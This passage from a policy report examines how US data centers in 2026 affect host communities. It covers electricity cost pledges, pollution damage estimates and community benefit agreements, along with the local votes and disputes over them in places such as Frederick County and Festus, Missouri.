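Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised in March 2026 to protect consumers from these costs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports that 55 utilities, 28 data center developers and 23 governors joined them in July. The promise is voluntary, and President Trump has called it "PR help" (Boak, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, 2026).

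Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to build or buy enough new power to meet their new demand. They also agree to pay for the power line upgrades their data centers require, and for the power and equipment that utilities add for them, whether or not they use it. If they did all of this on time, other customers would avoid much of the cost. But a data center can open years before the power plant meant to supply it, and until that plant is running, the data center competes for existing power and raises the price for everyone. The pledge sets no deadlines or penalties, and it does not cover water, noise, roads or air pollution.

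Some companies promise less, offering to pay only for their own lines and substations. In Zhou and colleagues' main Texas case, such a promise would not cover the 68 percent of the cost that came through wholesale prices.

OpenAI goes further in Georgia, where it says that its Effingham County campus will not raise residents' rates, that it will pay the full cost of serving the campus, and that the campus will use less power when demand is high. It also promises a public annual audit by an independent firm. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI paid for a substation, but the promise about rates is much harder to check because it requires estimating what residents would have paid without the campus.

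Special rates for large users can turn part of such a promise into an obligation. Suppose a utility installs equipment for a data center that costs $60 million a year to pay off, and the data center then uses only half the power it reserved. If it paid only for what it used, it would cover $30 million and other customers would owe the rest. A rate that required it to pay for at least 80 percent of its reserved power would collect $48 million, and other customers would owe $12 million. This protection lasts only as long as the contract. If the company can leave after 12 years and the equipment takes 30 to pay off, other customers bear the risk for the remaining 18 years.

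Virginia and Ohio have introduced minimum payments for very large users, according to HEC Paris. In September, the US House passed a bill on the subject 417–3. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the bill's principle that users of 100 megawatts or more should pay for the upgrades they need. The committee version, however, only required state regulators to consider ways of doing this. Howland reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) that analysts expected the bill to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

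Large transmission lines are a separate problem because they cross state borders and federal regulators oversee their rates. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order to PJM had failed to settle who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. A county can't settle that question in its own negotiations.

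### Air pollution and greenhouse gases

In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) estimated that generating electricity for about 2,800 US data centers caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Muller multiplied each data center's electricity use by the average emissions of its regional grid, then used a model to estimate how the pollution spread and how many early deaths it caused. Muller valued each death at about $10 million, the US government's standard figure.

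Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of the total, valued at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. With an older government value of $50 per ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion. If data centers run at 75 percent of capacity instead of the assumed 55 percent, the total rises to $33.6 billion. The estimate covers every kind of data center, including cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage. It leaves out noise, water use and exhaust from backup generators.

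Very little of this damage occurs in the host county. Climate damage is global, and the other $4.6 billion, from local air pollution, is mainly in large cities because more people breathe the air there. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each account for more than $10 million of it.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimated that the average data center opening between 2024 and 2030, which needs about 100 megawatts, causes $4.9 million a year in local air pollution damage. That is roughly $8 per megawatt-hour, compared with $18 in Muller's study. The estimates differ partly because Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues counted emissions from the plants that respond to extra demand, while Muller used the average for each region. Neither figure would apply to a campus with its own gas plant. Such a plant may protect other customers from higher bills, but it releases its exhaust in the host community.

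### Adding up the gains and losses

A community can combine these items in one formula:

Net balance = taxes and payments + residents' added income − public service costs − uncompensated damage

A hypothetical one-gigawatt campus costs $10 billion and is in a state that exempts servers from property tax. The land and buildings are worth $2 billion and the tax rate is 1.5 percent, so the company owes $30 million a year, or $15 million with a 50 percent abatement. A hundred residents get jobs that pay $30,000 more than they would otherwise have earned. Roads, fire protection and other services cost the county $4 million a year, and noise, traffic and similar damage come to $3 million.

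The campus also raises electricity bills by $5 a year for each of 5 million households, 20,000 of them in the host county. (In Zhou and colleagues' main Texas case, one gigawatt's proportional share of the increase is about $5 per household.)

| Yearly effect | No abatement | 50 percent abatement |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $30.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Residents' added income | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
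| Public service costs | −$4.0 million | −$4.0 million |
| Noise, traffic and similar damage | −$3.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Higher power bills in the county | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million |
| **County's net balance** | **$25.9 million** | **$10.9 million** |
| Higher power bills elsewhere | −$24.9 million | −$24.9 million |
| **Region's net balance** | **$1.0 million** | **−$14.0 million** |

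The county gains with or without the abatement, but the abatement turns the region's tiny gain into a loss. Counting air pollution would make the region's balance much worse. At Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' rate, a campus of this size would cause about $49 million of damage a year, although some of that would fall outside the region. However, part of what households pay in higher bills becomes profit for power plant owners, so the region loses less if those owners live there.

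Taxes and payments are the best-measured items, because they appear in bills and contracts. A county should count only the revenue it keeps after any cut in state school aid. It can estimate service costs from its own budget and from places that already have a data center. Residents' added income is as uncertain as the job estimates used to calculate it, and any figure for the cost of noise is close to a guess.

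The county can still decide without an exact figure for the damage. With the abatement, uncompensated damage would have to exceed $14 million a year, about four and a half times the estimate, before the county lost money overall. But the total doesn't show how the losses are spread. If the $3 million falls entirely on 300 households beside the site, they lose an average of $10,000 each a year while the county as a whole gains.

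The officials who approve the campus answer to the 20,000 households in their county, not to the other 4.98 million that pay higher bills. A $5 increase is too small to bring many people to a hearing in someone else's county. State utility regulators can better protect those customers because they set rates for the whole territory.

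## What community benefit agreements contain and how they are enforced

A community benefit agreement (CBA) can cover things that a tax bill can't, such as quieter fans or a new park. The best-known early example comes from Los Angeles. In 2001, the developer of a hotel and entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena needed city approval and wanted public subsidies. A coalition of neighborhood groups and unions, which could have fought the project, agreed to support it. In return, the developer promised affordable housing, local hiring, at least $1 million for parks, and a goal that 70 percent of the permanent jobs would pay a living wage.

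Communities have since negotiated similar contracts for mines, airports and power projects. Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, will get almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280-megawatt solar project, according to Columbia Law School.

Evidence on whether developers kept older agreements comes mostly from individual cases. In Brooklyn, the developer of the Atlantic Yards arena and housing project signed an agreement with eight community groups in 2005 but never hired the independent monitor it had promised. The World Resources Institute concludes that many past agreements failed because of vague wording, a lack of independent monitoring or weak enforcement, though it gives no failure rate. An example of vague wording is a promise to "strive to hire 30% of workers locally", which a developer could follow with 5% local hiring without clearly breaking the agreement. The institute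 cites the agreement for the Stillwater mine in Montana as one that has lasted, and the parties have amended it several times as the mine's operations changed.

### Who signs and who can sue

In the Los Angeles model, the developer signs with residents' own organizations. Those organizations can sue if the developer breaks a promise, but other residents usually can't. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, publishes a template that gives no rights or remedies to anyone except the parties and their successors. Other residents then depend on the organizations to sue, and by the time a promise is broken, the organizations may have broken up or be unable to afford a lawyer. Such agreements are still rare for data centers.

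More often, the developer signs with a city or county. The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), in Pennsylvania, is between the city and three companies, and no residents' group is a party. The city can sue, but courts generally don't let residents enforce a government's contract just because they benefit from it. If city officials choose to ignore a violation, residents can do little except vote them out. In PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, the nonprofit law firm Fair Shake calls these contracts "host community agreements" because residents often have no part in negotiating them.

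Other agreements mainly grant a tax break, and the company promises payments in return. Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new data center building from real property tax for 15 years. The company makes a yearly payment in lieu of taxes, starting at an estimated $1.2 million and distributed under a separate donation agreement. Since Ohio doesn't tax servers either, the company will owe little property tax except on the land. If a company breaks its promises, the government that granted the tax break can often end it without suing. But a school district that lost revenue because of the tax break usually can't enforce the agreement unless it also signed.

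### What ten data center agreements cover

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has compared ten data center agreements and treats them all as community benefit agreements, although only Lancaster's has that title. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes how researchers followed up on news stories and blog posts, then requested public records where necessary. That method mostly finds agreements that someone has already written about, so the ten are not a representative sample.

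| Subject | Agreements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 10 |
| Taxes | 9 |
| Transparency | 9 |
| Remedies for broken promises | 9 |
| Transfer to another company | 9 |
| Roads, pipes and other public works | 8 |
| Payments to the community | 8 |
| Jobs | 7 |
| Energy | 6 |
| Water | 6 |
| Mortgages and foreclosure | 6 |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting | 3 |
| Eminent domain | 3 |
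| Electronic waste | 2 |

These counts make the agreements look stronger than they are, because an agreement can mention a subject without promising anything. In DeKalb, Illinois, clean energy is optional. In Pima County, Arizona, the developer decides whether to make the listed payments. In Festus, Missouri, the city code already imposes the agreement's noise limit of 60 decibels at a residential property line.

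Lancaster's agreement has the most detail about how the data centers will operate. It runs for 20 years and covers two campuses of 75 acres each. Each campus can use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day, while the previous user averaged at least 100,000, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The owners must also train first responders for free and repay the city for any emergency that costs it more than $25,000.

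The wording on noise and energy is looser. Each campus must stay below the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks, but the agreement sets no decibel figure, and Columbia Law School points out that the limit may not cover the two campuses' combined noise. All electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources," which allows the owners to use ordinary grid power and buy renewable energy credits. The agreement leaves much else to plans that the owners will write later, including those for local hiring and electronic waste.

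Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated more money and some firmer numerical limits. The developer is to pay more than $110 million for listed projects, such as school renovations, a fire engine and a job training center, and the county can move money between them without seeking approval. The noise limit is 55 decibels at the property line, where zoning would have allowed 70. The county will build a system, at the developer's expense, to supply treated wastewater for cooling. The developer's maximum allocation of drinking water will then fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. The developer must also publicly support a state law that would tax data center equipment.

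In return, the county freezes its zoning rules for the project during construction. If it later restricts the project, that counts as a breach of contract and pauses all the developer's deadlines. DeKalb's agreement similarly exempts its developer from most later city ordinances. A local government that finds after five years that its noise limit is too loose may be unable to tighten it.

In St. Louis, the developer is to pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million. It must give the city a noise report from an independent firm every year, and write a plan for closing the site if it stands vacant for more than a year. The clean energy terms are weak. The developer must only make "reasonable efforts" to get half its energy from renewable sources within five years and, if it fails, "endeavor" to buy credits. Some of its firmer duties, such as closed-loop cooling, come from its zoning permit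 rather than the agreement.

### Job promises and unfinished agreements

According to FAS's descriptions, three of the ten agreements include financial penalties for companies that employ too few people. El Paso can reduce its tax payments to Meta if the company employs fewer than 50 people. The developer in Warrenton, Missouri, owes extra payments unless it creates 35 jobs in each of two phases, at an average wage of at least $100,000. In St. Louis, the developer owes damages if it hires fewer people than agreed. These penalties seem to contradict FAS's conclusion that none of the ten agreements contains binding job requirements, although FAS may have meant that the clauses cannot force a company to hire anyone.

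The other job figures are much weaker commitments. Marysville's 50 jobs are explicitly a good-faith estimate. Lancaster's expected 150 jobs appear only in the background section. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Template Community Benefits Agreement* (2024) notes that such sections are not a binding part of a contract. The owners must set percentage goals for local hiring and then make "good faith efforts" to meet them.

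FAS also describes all ten agreements as executed, meaning signed, but some may not be final. It refers to a "forthcoming final" version in St. Louis and says some of the remedies may still be under negotiation. Its information on Warrenton comes from a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement, not from the contract. Frederick County's text was open for public comment when FAS described it. The largest payment and two of the three job penalties come from these three agreements, so the signed contracts could be less favorable to the hosts.

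### Payments compared with tax breaks

A large community payment can distract from a much larger tax break in the same deal. The table compares the two in the seven agreements with the clearest terms.

| Host | Promised payments | Local tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | $20 million | None from the city |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Rebates estimated at $529 million |
| Festus | $45 million | 75 to 100 percent of equipment tax for 25 years |
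| El Paso | None listed | Up to $550 million |
| St. Louis | Almost $16 million | None |
| Warrenton | About $79 million | 75 percent of most equipment tax for 15 to 20 years |
| Frederick County | More than $110 million | None listed |

A company that gets no tax break makes the payment in addition to its ordinary taxes. In Cedar Rapids, the company pays 3.4 cents into a community fund for each dollar of tax the city gives back. The $18 million, spread over the life of the project, is less than the town of Byron will get from its solar farm.

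FAS says a community fund should receive at least as much as the developer saves from a tax abatement, so that the local government is made whole. If the abatement saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, the fund should receive at least $900. This rule holds only if the data center would have come anyway. If it would have gone elsewhere, even a small payment leaves the government better off, provided the project covers the costs it creates for the government.

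If officials are unsure whether the company would build without a rebate, the better choice depends on how likely they think that is. Cedar Rapids expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax over 20 years. After the rebates, $471 million would remain, and the fund brings the total to $489 million. If officials thought there was a 30 percent chance that the company would build without a rebate, refusing one would be worth $300 million on average, so the deal would be better. At 70 percent, refusing would be worth $700 million on average, which is more than the deal. The two choices are equal at about 49 percent, before counting any costs to the city.

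Without the community fund, the break-even point would be 47 percent instead of 49. The fund therefore makes very little difference to whether the deal is a good one. What matters is how much tax the city keeps and whether the company really needed the rebate. (Cedar Rapids also gives back 75 percent of a fee on the data centers' electricity, which would lower both figures slightly.)

The Festus deal depends even more on a tax abatement, because the developer owes the payments only if it gets one. The developer would pay $3 million a year for five years and $5 million a year for the next five, for a total of $40 million, plus $5 million for a fire station. In return, it would owe no equipment tax for the first five years, 5 percent of the usual amount for the next ten and 25 percent for the ten after that.

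Over 25 years, the developer would avoid the equivalent of 22 full years of equipment tax. The $45 million would make up for that only if the tax would otherwise have averaged about $2 million a year or less. At Loudoun County's rates, the tax on $700 million of servers would be higher than that even after they had fully depreciated. Festus could still gain from the deal, since it would collect the full tax on land and buildings, but only if the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere.

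Under its deal, Warrenton would issue $85 billion in Missouri Chapter 100 bonds, which FAS calculates is about $10 million for each resident. The city doesn't repay these bonds out of its own taxes, so the cost to local governments is the tax revenue they give up. The promised payments would offset that lost revenue only if the equipment tax would have averaged about $7 million a year or less over 15 years, which is very little for a project with bonds of that size.

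A host community can also benefit from a voluntary payment instead of taxes if the state would cut its school aid in response to higher tax revenue but not in response to the payment.

### Securing the money

A company is more likely to pay if the host community can collect without suing. The data center owners in Lancaster must give the city either a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if they don't) for the full $20 million or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. This backing matters because the owners are limited liability companies, and a court normally can't make a parent company pay such a company's debts. The World Resources Institute recommends that the parent company sign the agreement too.

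Each of two funds receives installments of $2.5 million when the owners get construction financing and when a data center opens. If the owners never build some of the data centers, the city may not get all the money.

A separate $10 million letter of credit backs Lancaster's clean energy promise. The amount falls by $2.5 million for each data center that opens in compliance, and the owners have no liability beyond it. Breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. If renewable energy credits cost $3 per megawatt-hour, a data center using 100 megawatts around the clock would spend about $53 million on them over 20 years.

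A guaranteed assessed value protects a host community's tax revenue if the assessor values the property below the guaranteed amount. If a contract guarantees a value of $1 billion, the assessor values the property at $600 million and the tax rate is 2 percent, the developer pays an extra $8 million a year to cover the $400 million difference. Microsoft's promise in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a limited version of this, but FAS mentions no such guarantee in the ten agreements it covers.

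St. Louis chose weaker protection. The developer owes only 15 percent of any shortfall in tax revenue, which in effect guarantees the city about $65 million of the $432.3 million it expects over ten years. The city will check the figures every year from 2029.

Payments like these are liquidated damages, sums the parties fix in advance so that nobody has to prove the size of the loss later. Courts generally enforce them if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. They suit job and revenue targets because a city would struggle to prove in court what 20 missing jobs had cost it.

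Marysville's agreement has a clawback. If a data center there shuts down for more than a year, the city can recover some or all of the exempted tax for the year it closed and the two years before. A lien on the property secures the debt. But a company that closed in the twelfth year of its exemption would still keep the savings from the first nine years.

### Loopholes and oversight

Most agreements give a company time to fix a violation before the host can act. This cure period is 15 days in DeKalb, 30 in Festus, 30 to 60 in Lancaster, 60 in Cedar Rapids and Frederick County, and 90 in Marysville. A cure period is reasonable for a late payment but works badly for noise, because a data center could keep its neighbors awake for weeks, fix the problem on the last day and owe nothing. The World Resources Institute suggests penalties for each day of a violation, which would remove that incentive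 to wait.

Several agreements also limit what a host can recover in court. In Festus, DeKalb and Pima County, the parties waived consequential damages, which cover indirect losses. If a developer finished a water main a year late and a homebuilder canceled a project as a result, the host couldn't recover the tax it would have collected on the homes.

Pima County also gave up the right to ask a court to order the company to keep its promises. A dispute over renewable energy can't go to court at all. The two sides have to meet, and if they still disagree, they go to a mediator whose advice neither has to follow.

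A data center may change hands several times during a 20-year agreement. In Lancaster, a buyer must take on the seller's obligations before it gets the property. Frederick County has to approve a transfer in writing, and its agreement binds every later owner of the land. Marysville's developer, however, can transfer the agreement to an affiliate without the city's approval, and the developer is freed from liability once it notifies the city. If the affiliate owned little besides the site, the city would have few other assets to pursue.

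A lender can also take over the property if the owner stops repaying its loans. Frederick County requires lenders to accept that its agreement ranks ahead of their mortgages, which should keep the agreement in force after a foreclosure. El Paso's agreement places no obligations on lenders, and the city has promised to negotiate a new agreement with them in good faith if part of the existing one ends.

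Enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation. Lancaster's data center owners must report on clean energy to the city council every April, but the city can make a noise complaint only once every two years. El Paso can inspect its data center once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. Festus gets no regular reports on water or energy. Small towns may also lack the staff to read technical reports or the money to sue, so the World Resources Institute wants developers to pay for independent experts.

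Nobody yet knows how well the clauses on closing a data center work. Several of the people FAS interviewed said they had never heard of one shutting down.

### States that require or reward agreements

In 2026, the governors of Pennsylvania, Illinois and Michigan all called on data center developers to sign agreements with host communities (Cheuk, 2026, *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*). Pennsylvania has acted most directly. On August 18, Governor Josh Shapiro signed *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor’s Office, 2026), which created two routes to state environmental permits for data centers that use more than 25 megawatts at peak.

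To take the faster route, a developer must sign a consent order, a binding agreement with the state's environmental department. The department then reviews each permit application as it comes in. If the developer doesn't sign, the department won't start its review until the project has all its local approvals, and it won't issue any permit until it has reviewed every application. On both routes, the project needs local approval before the department issues any permit.

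The consent order requires the developer to offer a CBA. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes a 33-page template under which the developer must offer an agreement to both the municipality and the county. The agreement must address noise, lighting, traffic, emergency response, financial contributions and other local concerns. This is a little stronger than the state's earlier standards, which required only "good faith discussions" about an agreement and let the host waive any of the subjects, according to Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*.

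The template requires developers only to offer a community benefit agreement, though some descriptions make the rule sound stricter. Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) says developers must "enter into meaningful community benefit agreements," and Cheuk writes that they must have agreed to sign one. The order itself sets no minimum payment, so a developer could perhaps comply by offering a town $50,000. The town could turn that down, but it couldn't use the order to sue the state for accepting such a weak offer.

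Since August 18, only projects with a signed consent order can apply for Pennsylvania's sales-tax exemption. The tax is 6 percent, so a company that buys $3 billion of servers would save $180 million with the exemption, far more than any payment in the ten agreements. A developer can still build without signing (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro's new data center order does*), but it would have higher costs and probably a longer wait.

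The order protects a town's power to refuse a project. That is a better argument for it than Shapiro's, which is that some of the world's biggest companies can afford to be good neighbors. Previously, a developer could get state permits and start moving earth before it had zoning approval. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun. Requiring local approval first probably helps towns more than the CBA offer does, because a town that can still say no can negotiate its own terms. That power is limited, though, because Pennsylvania municipalities must allow every kind of land use somewhere within their borders.

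Lawyers doubt that all of Pennsylvania's data center order will survive in court. Some permit programs require the department to decide within a set time, and it may not be lawful to reject an application because the developer hasn't signed a consent order or obtained local approval, according to Bockis, Dixon and Witmer in *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*. They add that towns will now have to decide before they can see the state's assessment of a project's environmental effects.

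PennFuture, an environmental group, objects that the order doesn't require CBAs for all data centers or set minimum terms, and that the template doesn't encourage developers to negotiate with residents. The template is also only a starting point. In *DEP Update*, a presentation on the order, Robinson describes the consent order as having "some flexibility built in." That flexibility may help a town with unusual needs, but it also lets developers negotiate weaker terms. Linda Van Eman, who lives near a proposed campus in western Pennsylvania, told state officials that protections should be enforceable standards, not "commitments developers can choose whether to make."

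Bills in Michigan and Illinois would go further by requiring agreements. In Michigan, a local government would need an agreement with the developer before approving zoning. The Illinois bill would require an agreement with a coalition of community organizations or a local advisory board, a requirement that would address PennFuture's complaint about leaving residents out. New Jersey has so far offered only advice. NJEDA's *General Guidance* advises towns to assess a project's effect on their infrastructure and consult residents before finalizing any terms.

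The industry's main objection is delay. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition told Cheuk that a developer could spend 10 or 12 months negotiating and then lose the project anyway. That risk is real, and a deadline for negotiations could limit it. A requirement to reach an agreement can also fail to protect residents, because officials who badly want a data center can satisfy it by signing a weak agreement.

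Another criticism is that these agreements buy consent. In a traditional CBA, residents' groups promise to support the project or at least not to oppose it. The Federation of American Scientists advises coalitions to leave out "intractable opponents," along with people who would support the project without any agreement. This makes a deal easier to reach, but the developer can then claim the community's support even though the project's strongest opponents had no part in the talks.

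The federation responds that a community can always reject a poor offer and keep fighting, but this works only while the community can still stop the project. Lancaster negotiated after officials had issued zoning opinions and demolition had begun, and the federation blames that timing for the lack of hiring targets, air monitoring and an independent residents' board. Abre' Conner of the NAACP told Cheuk that CBAs are useful when a data center is inevitable. An agreement can then reduce the harm, but signing one is not good evidence that residents wanted the project.

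## How disputes over the agreements have ended

By late 2026, most Americans did not want a data center near their homes. In a national survey that June, 65 percent were opposed. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Developers kept offering agreements to host communities, but officials who signed one risked losing their seats, and at least one official backed out of a deal two weeks after announcing it.

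The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) collected 42 local measures on data centers from 24 states. One dates from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026. Twenty-three are zoning rules and 14 are moratoria, including those in Denver, Minneapolis, Seattle and New Orleans. The list is incomplete, but that can't explain such a large jump in 2026.

Local officials also told FAS that residents used to object to noise, air pollution or how close a building was to their homes, but that over the previous six to twelve months many had come to oppose data centers in general. Developers have little to offer these residents, because measures such as quieter fans only address specific complaints.

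On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which created the country's first statewide pause on data center permits.

### What voters decided

In Monterey Park, California, 86 percent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centers on June 2, 2026. It was the first ban in the country to pass by public vote, and only another ballot measure can overturn it, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

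On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) groups the measures by what each would do if passed.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban (large data centers only, or with narrow exceptions) | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
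| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning of particular sites | 4 | Defeated |
| Adding data centers to the permitted uses of a site | 1 | Defeated |
| Keeping a village's summary of terms for negotiations | 1 | Defeated |
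| Extra review of some developments, including data centers | 1 | Defeated |

Only the last result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favored the industry. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures they decided earlier in the year.

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 percent of voters across 41 ballot measures sided against data centers, and that residents put more than half of the measures on the ballot by initiative. People collect signatures where a project has already angered them, so the 77 percent reflects opinion in towns with an active dispute, not the country as a whole. Nine of the measures were only advisory.

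Hardly any of these votes were on the terms of an offer. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, could decide whether to ban data centers, but couldn't choose to admit one for $50 million. The closest thing to a vote on terms was in Ashville, Ohio, where voters rejected a summary of terms that the village had written to guide its negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. Perry, Ohio, instead required hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

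Two cities can still approve large projects, but only after a public vote. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one for any project costing more than $450 million on a former industrial property where a data center has been proposed. Developers there have to make an offer that voters will still support after a campaign, which is harder than winning a council vote and leaves much less room for secrecy. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote in December on bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

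### Lancaster and Saline Township

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed its $20 million agreement in late 2025, after demolition had begun, so the city was negotiating how the data centers would operate, not whether they would be built. It still got firm limits on water use and secure backing for the payments.

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted down a rezoning for the developer Related Digital, which wanted to build what became a 1.4-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled in October and let the campus go ahead. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund, and agreed to limits on noise and water use. State regulators approved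 the project's power contracts that December.

The township's refusal could stand only if the township could defend it in court. A small rural government facing a company with billions of dollars at stake could lose the case, and the legal bills alone might have been more than it could afford. Settling was probably better than losing, but it was much worse than bargaining before the vote, when the developer was still in a hurry and had not yet sued.

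### Frederick County

Frederick County, Maryland, ended up rejecting the agreement with the largest community payment of the ten that FAS compared.

The county council in Frederick County, Maryland, had approved a 2,614-acre zone for data centers, and residents wanted to repeal it in a referendum in November 2026. A judge blocked the vote, agreeing with developers that an ordinance is not a law subject to referendum under the county's charter (Law360, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). The state's highest court upheld the decision at the end of June (Key, 2026, *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum*). The courts also found the wording of the referendum question unclear.

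The developers had won in court, but their political position was getting worse. According to observers interviewed in WTOP News's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026), anger about data centers helped unseat local politicians in some Maryland counties in the June primaries. Within days of the ruling, the county paused new data center development.

On September 1, Frederick County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced a $110 million agreement with Catellus, the main developer of a planned campus in Adamstown. The money included $30 million for an elementary school and $30 million for a park. The county would have frozen its development rules for the site for at least eight years and possibly 13, WCBM's *SUN* (2026) reported. *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Fitzwater rejected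 the agreement on September 14 after hearing residents' concerns, and extended the pause on applications from the end of the year to July 1, 2027.

Whether the county gained depends on what it does during the pause. The court ruling left the data center zone in place. If the pause ends and nothing else changes, Catellus could apply to build under the ordinary rules, without the agreement's stricter noise limit or the $110 million. But the county can now tighten those rules for everyone, which the agreement would have prevented it from doing at this site.

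### Festus

In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000, the council gave up its best bargaining power before negotiations began. In November 2025 it annexed about 240 acres for the developer CRG, then rezoned a total of about 370 acres for industry, both by unanimous votes. The city hired a consultant to negotiate an agreement only after those votes. By March 2026, the city attorney, Brian Malone, was telling residents that CRG could build a data center even if the council rejected the agreement, and that rejection would only remove the agreement's environmental restrictions and its voluntary buyout program for neighbors.

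According to Leader Publications' *Council OKs data center agreement*, Malone expected the agreement to bring all local governments a total of $1.3 billion over its life, including $800 million in property tax and payments in lieu of taxes. The city would get $89 million of that $800 million over 25 years. It would get much more from its utility tax, which Malone put at $8 million a year at first and $22 million a year from 2031. At $22 million a year, the tax would bring in more than the deal's $45 million in community payments in a little over two years. But that revenue depends on the data center reaching full power, and CRG had not named a company to operate it.

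A few weeks earlier, residents had heard a consultant's estimate of $10.5 million a year in new tax revenue and CRG's figure of $30 million to $40 million, according to Hoodline's *Festus Data Center Deal Dangles $10.5 Million, Triggers Neighborhood Fight* (2026). Malone's total averages $52 million a year if the agreement runs for 25 years. Skeptical residents had good reason to doubt all three figures, though they may cover different taxes and stages of the project.

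The complaints were at least as much about the council's conduct. Emails that the city released in December 2025 showed that council members had met CRG's representatives in groups too small to form a quorum, which kept the meetings private. The city administrator at the time said this was not unusual. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2026) reported that officials had held private talks with the developer for more than two years before the public found out. In February, opponents submitted 1,400 signatures for a public vote on a ten-year ban, and the city's lawyers replied that Festus could not legally put such a ban on the ballot.

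At the council's meeting on March 30, all 27 residents who spoke opposed the project. One had counted 19 uses of "weasel words" in the 29-page agreement. The council approved it 6–2. The next day, Mayor Sam Richards said the protesters did not represent most of Festus.

Eight days after the vote, all four incumbents running for reelection lost to opponents of the project. *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* (Tomich, 2026) attributes the result to a surge in turnout and widespread frustration with the approval process. One of the four, Brian Wehner, had voted against the agreement. His defeat is consistent with voters punishing the council for its conduct, though they may also have held the earlier votes to annex and rezone the land against him.

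The election did not stop the project. In June, the council rejected petitions to recall the mayor and three remaining supporters of the data center, by 4–3 votes. Opponents had won four of the seven filled seats, so at least one of them must have been absent or voted against the recalls. A council majority then approved further annexations for the project in August (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*) and engineering work on the water system in September.

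Opponents' best remaining chance is in court. The day after the election, a residents' group called Wake Up JeffCo and several neighbors sued to reverse the rezoning and the agreement. Carbery reports in *Data center summary judgment hearing set* that a judge will consider on December 10 whether to decide the case without a trial. If the court reverses the rezoning, the city would regain the power to refuse the project, which it gave up in November 2025.

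### Port Washington

Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on the same day as Festus, and its vote also came too late to change the deal that had provoked it. In November 2025, the city had created a $458 million tax increment financing (TIF) district for a $15 billion campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Great Lakes Neighbors United then gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a rule requiring voters' approval of any new TIF district above $10 million. The rule passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66.4 percent, with turnout of nearly 51 percent, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026).

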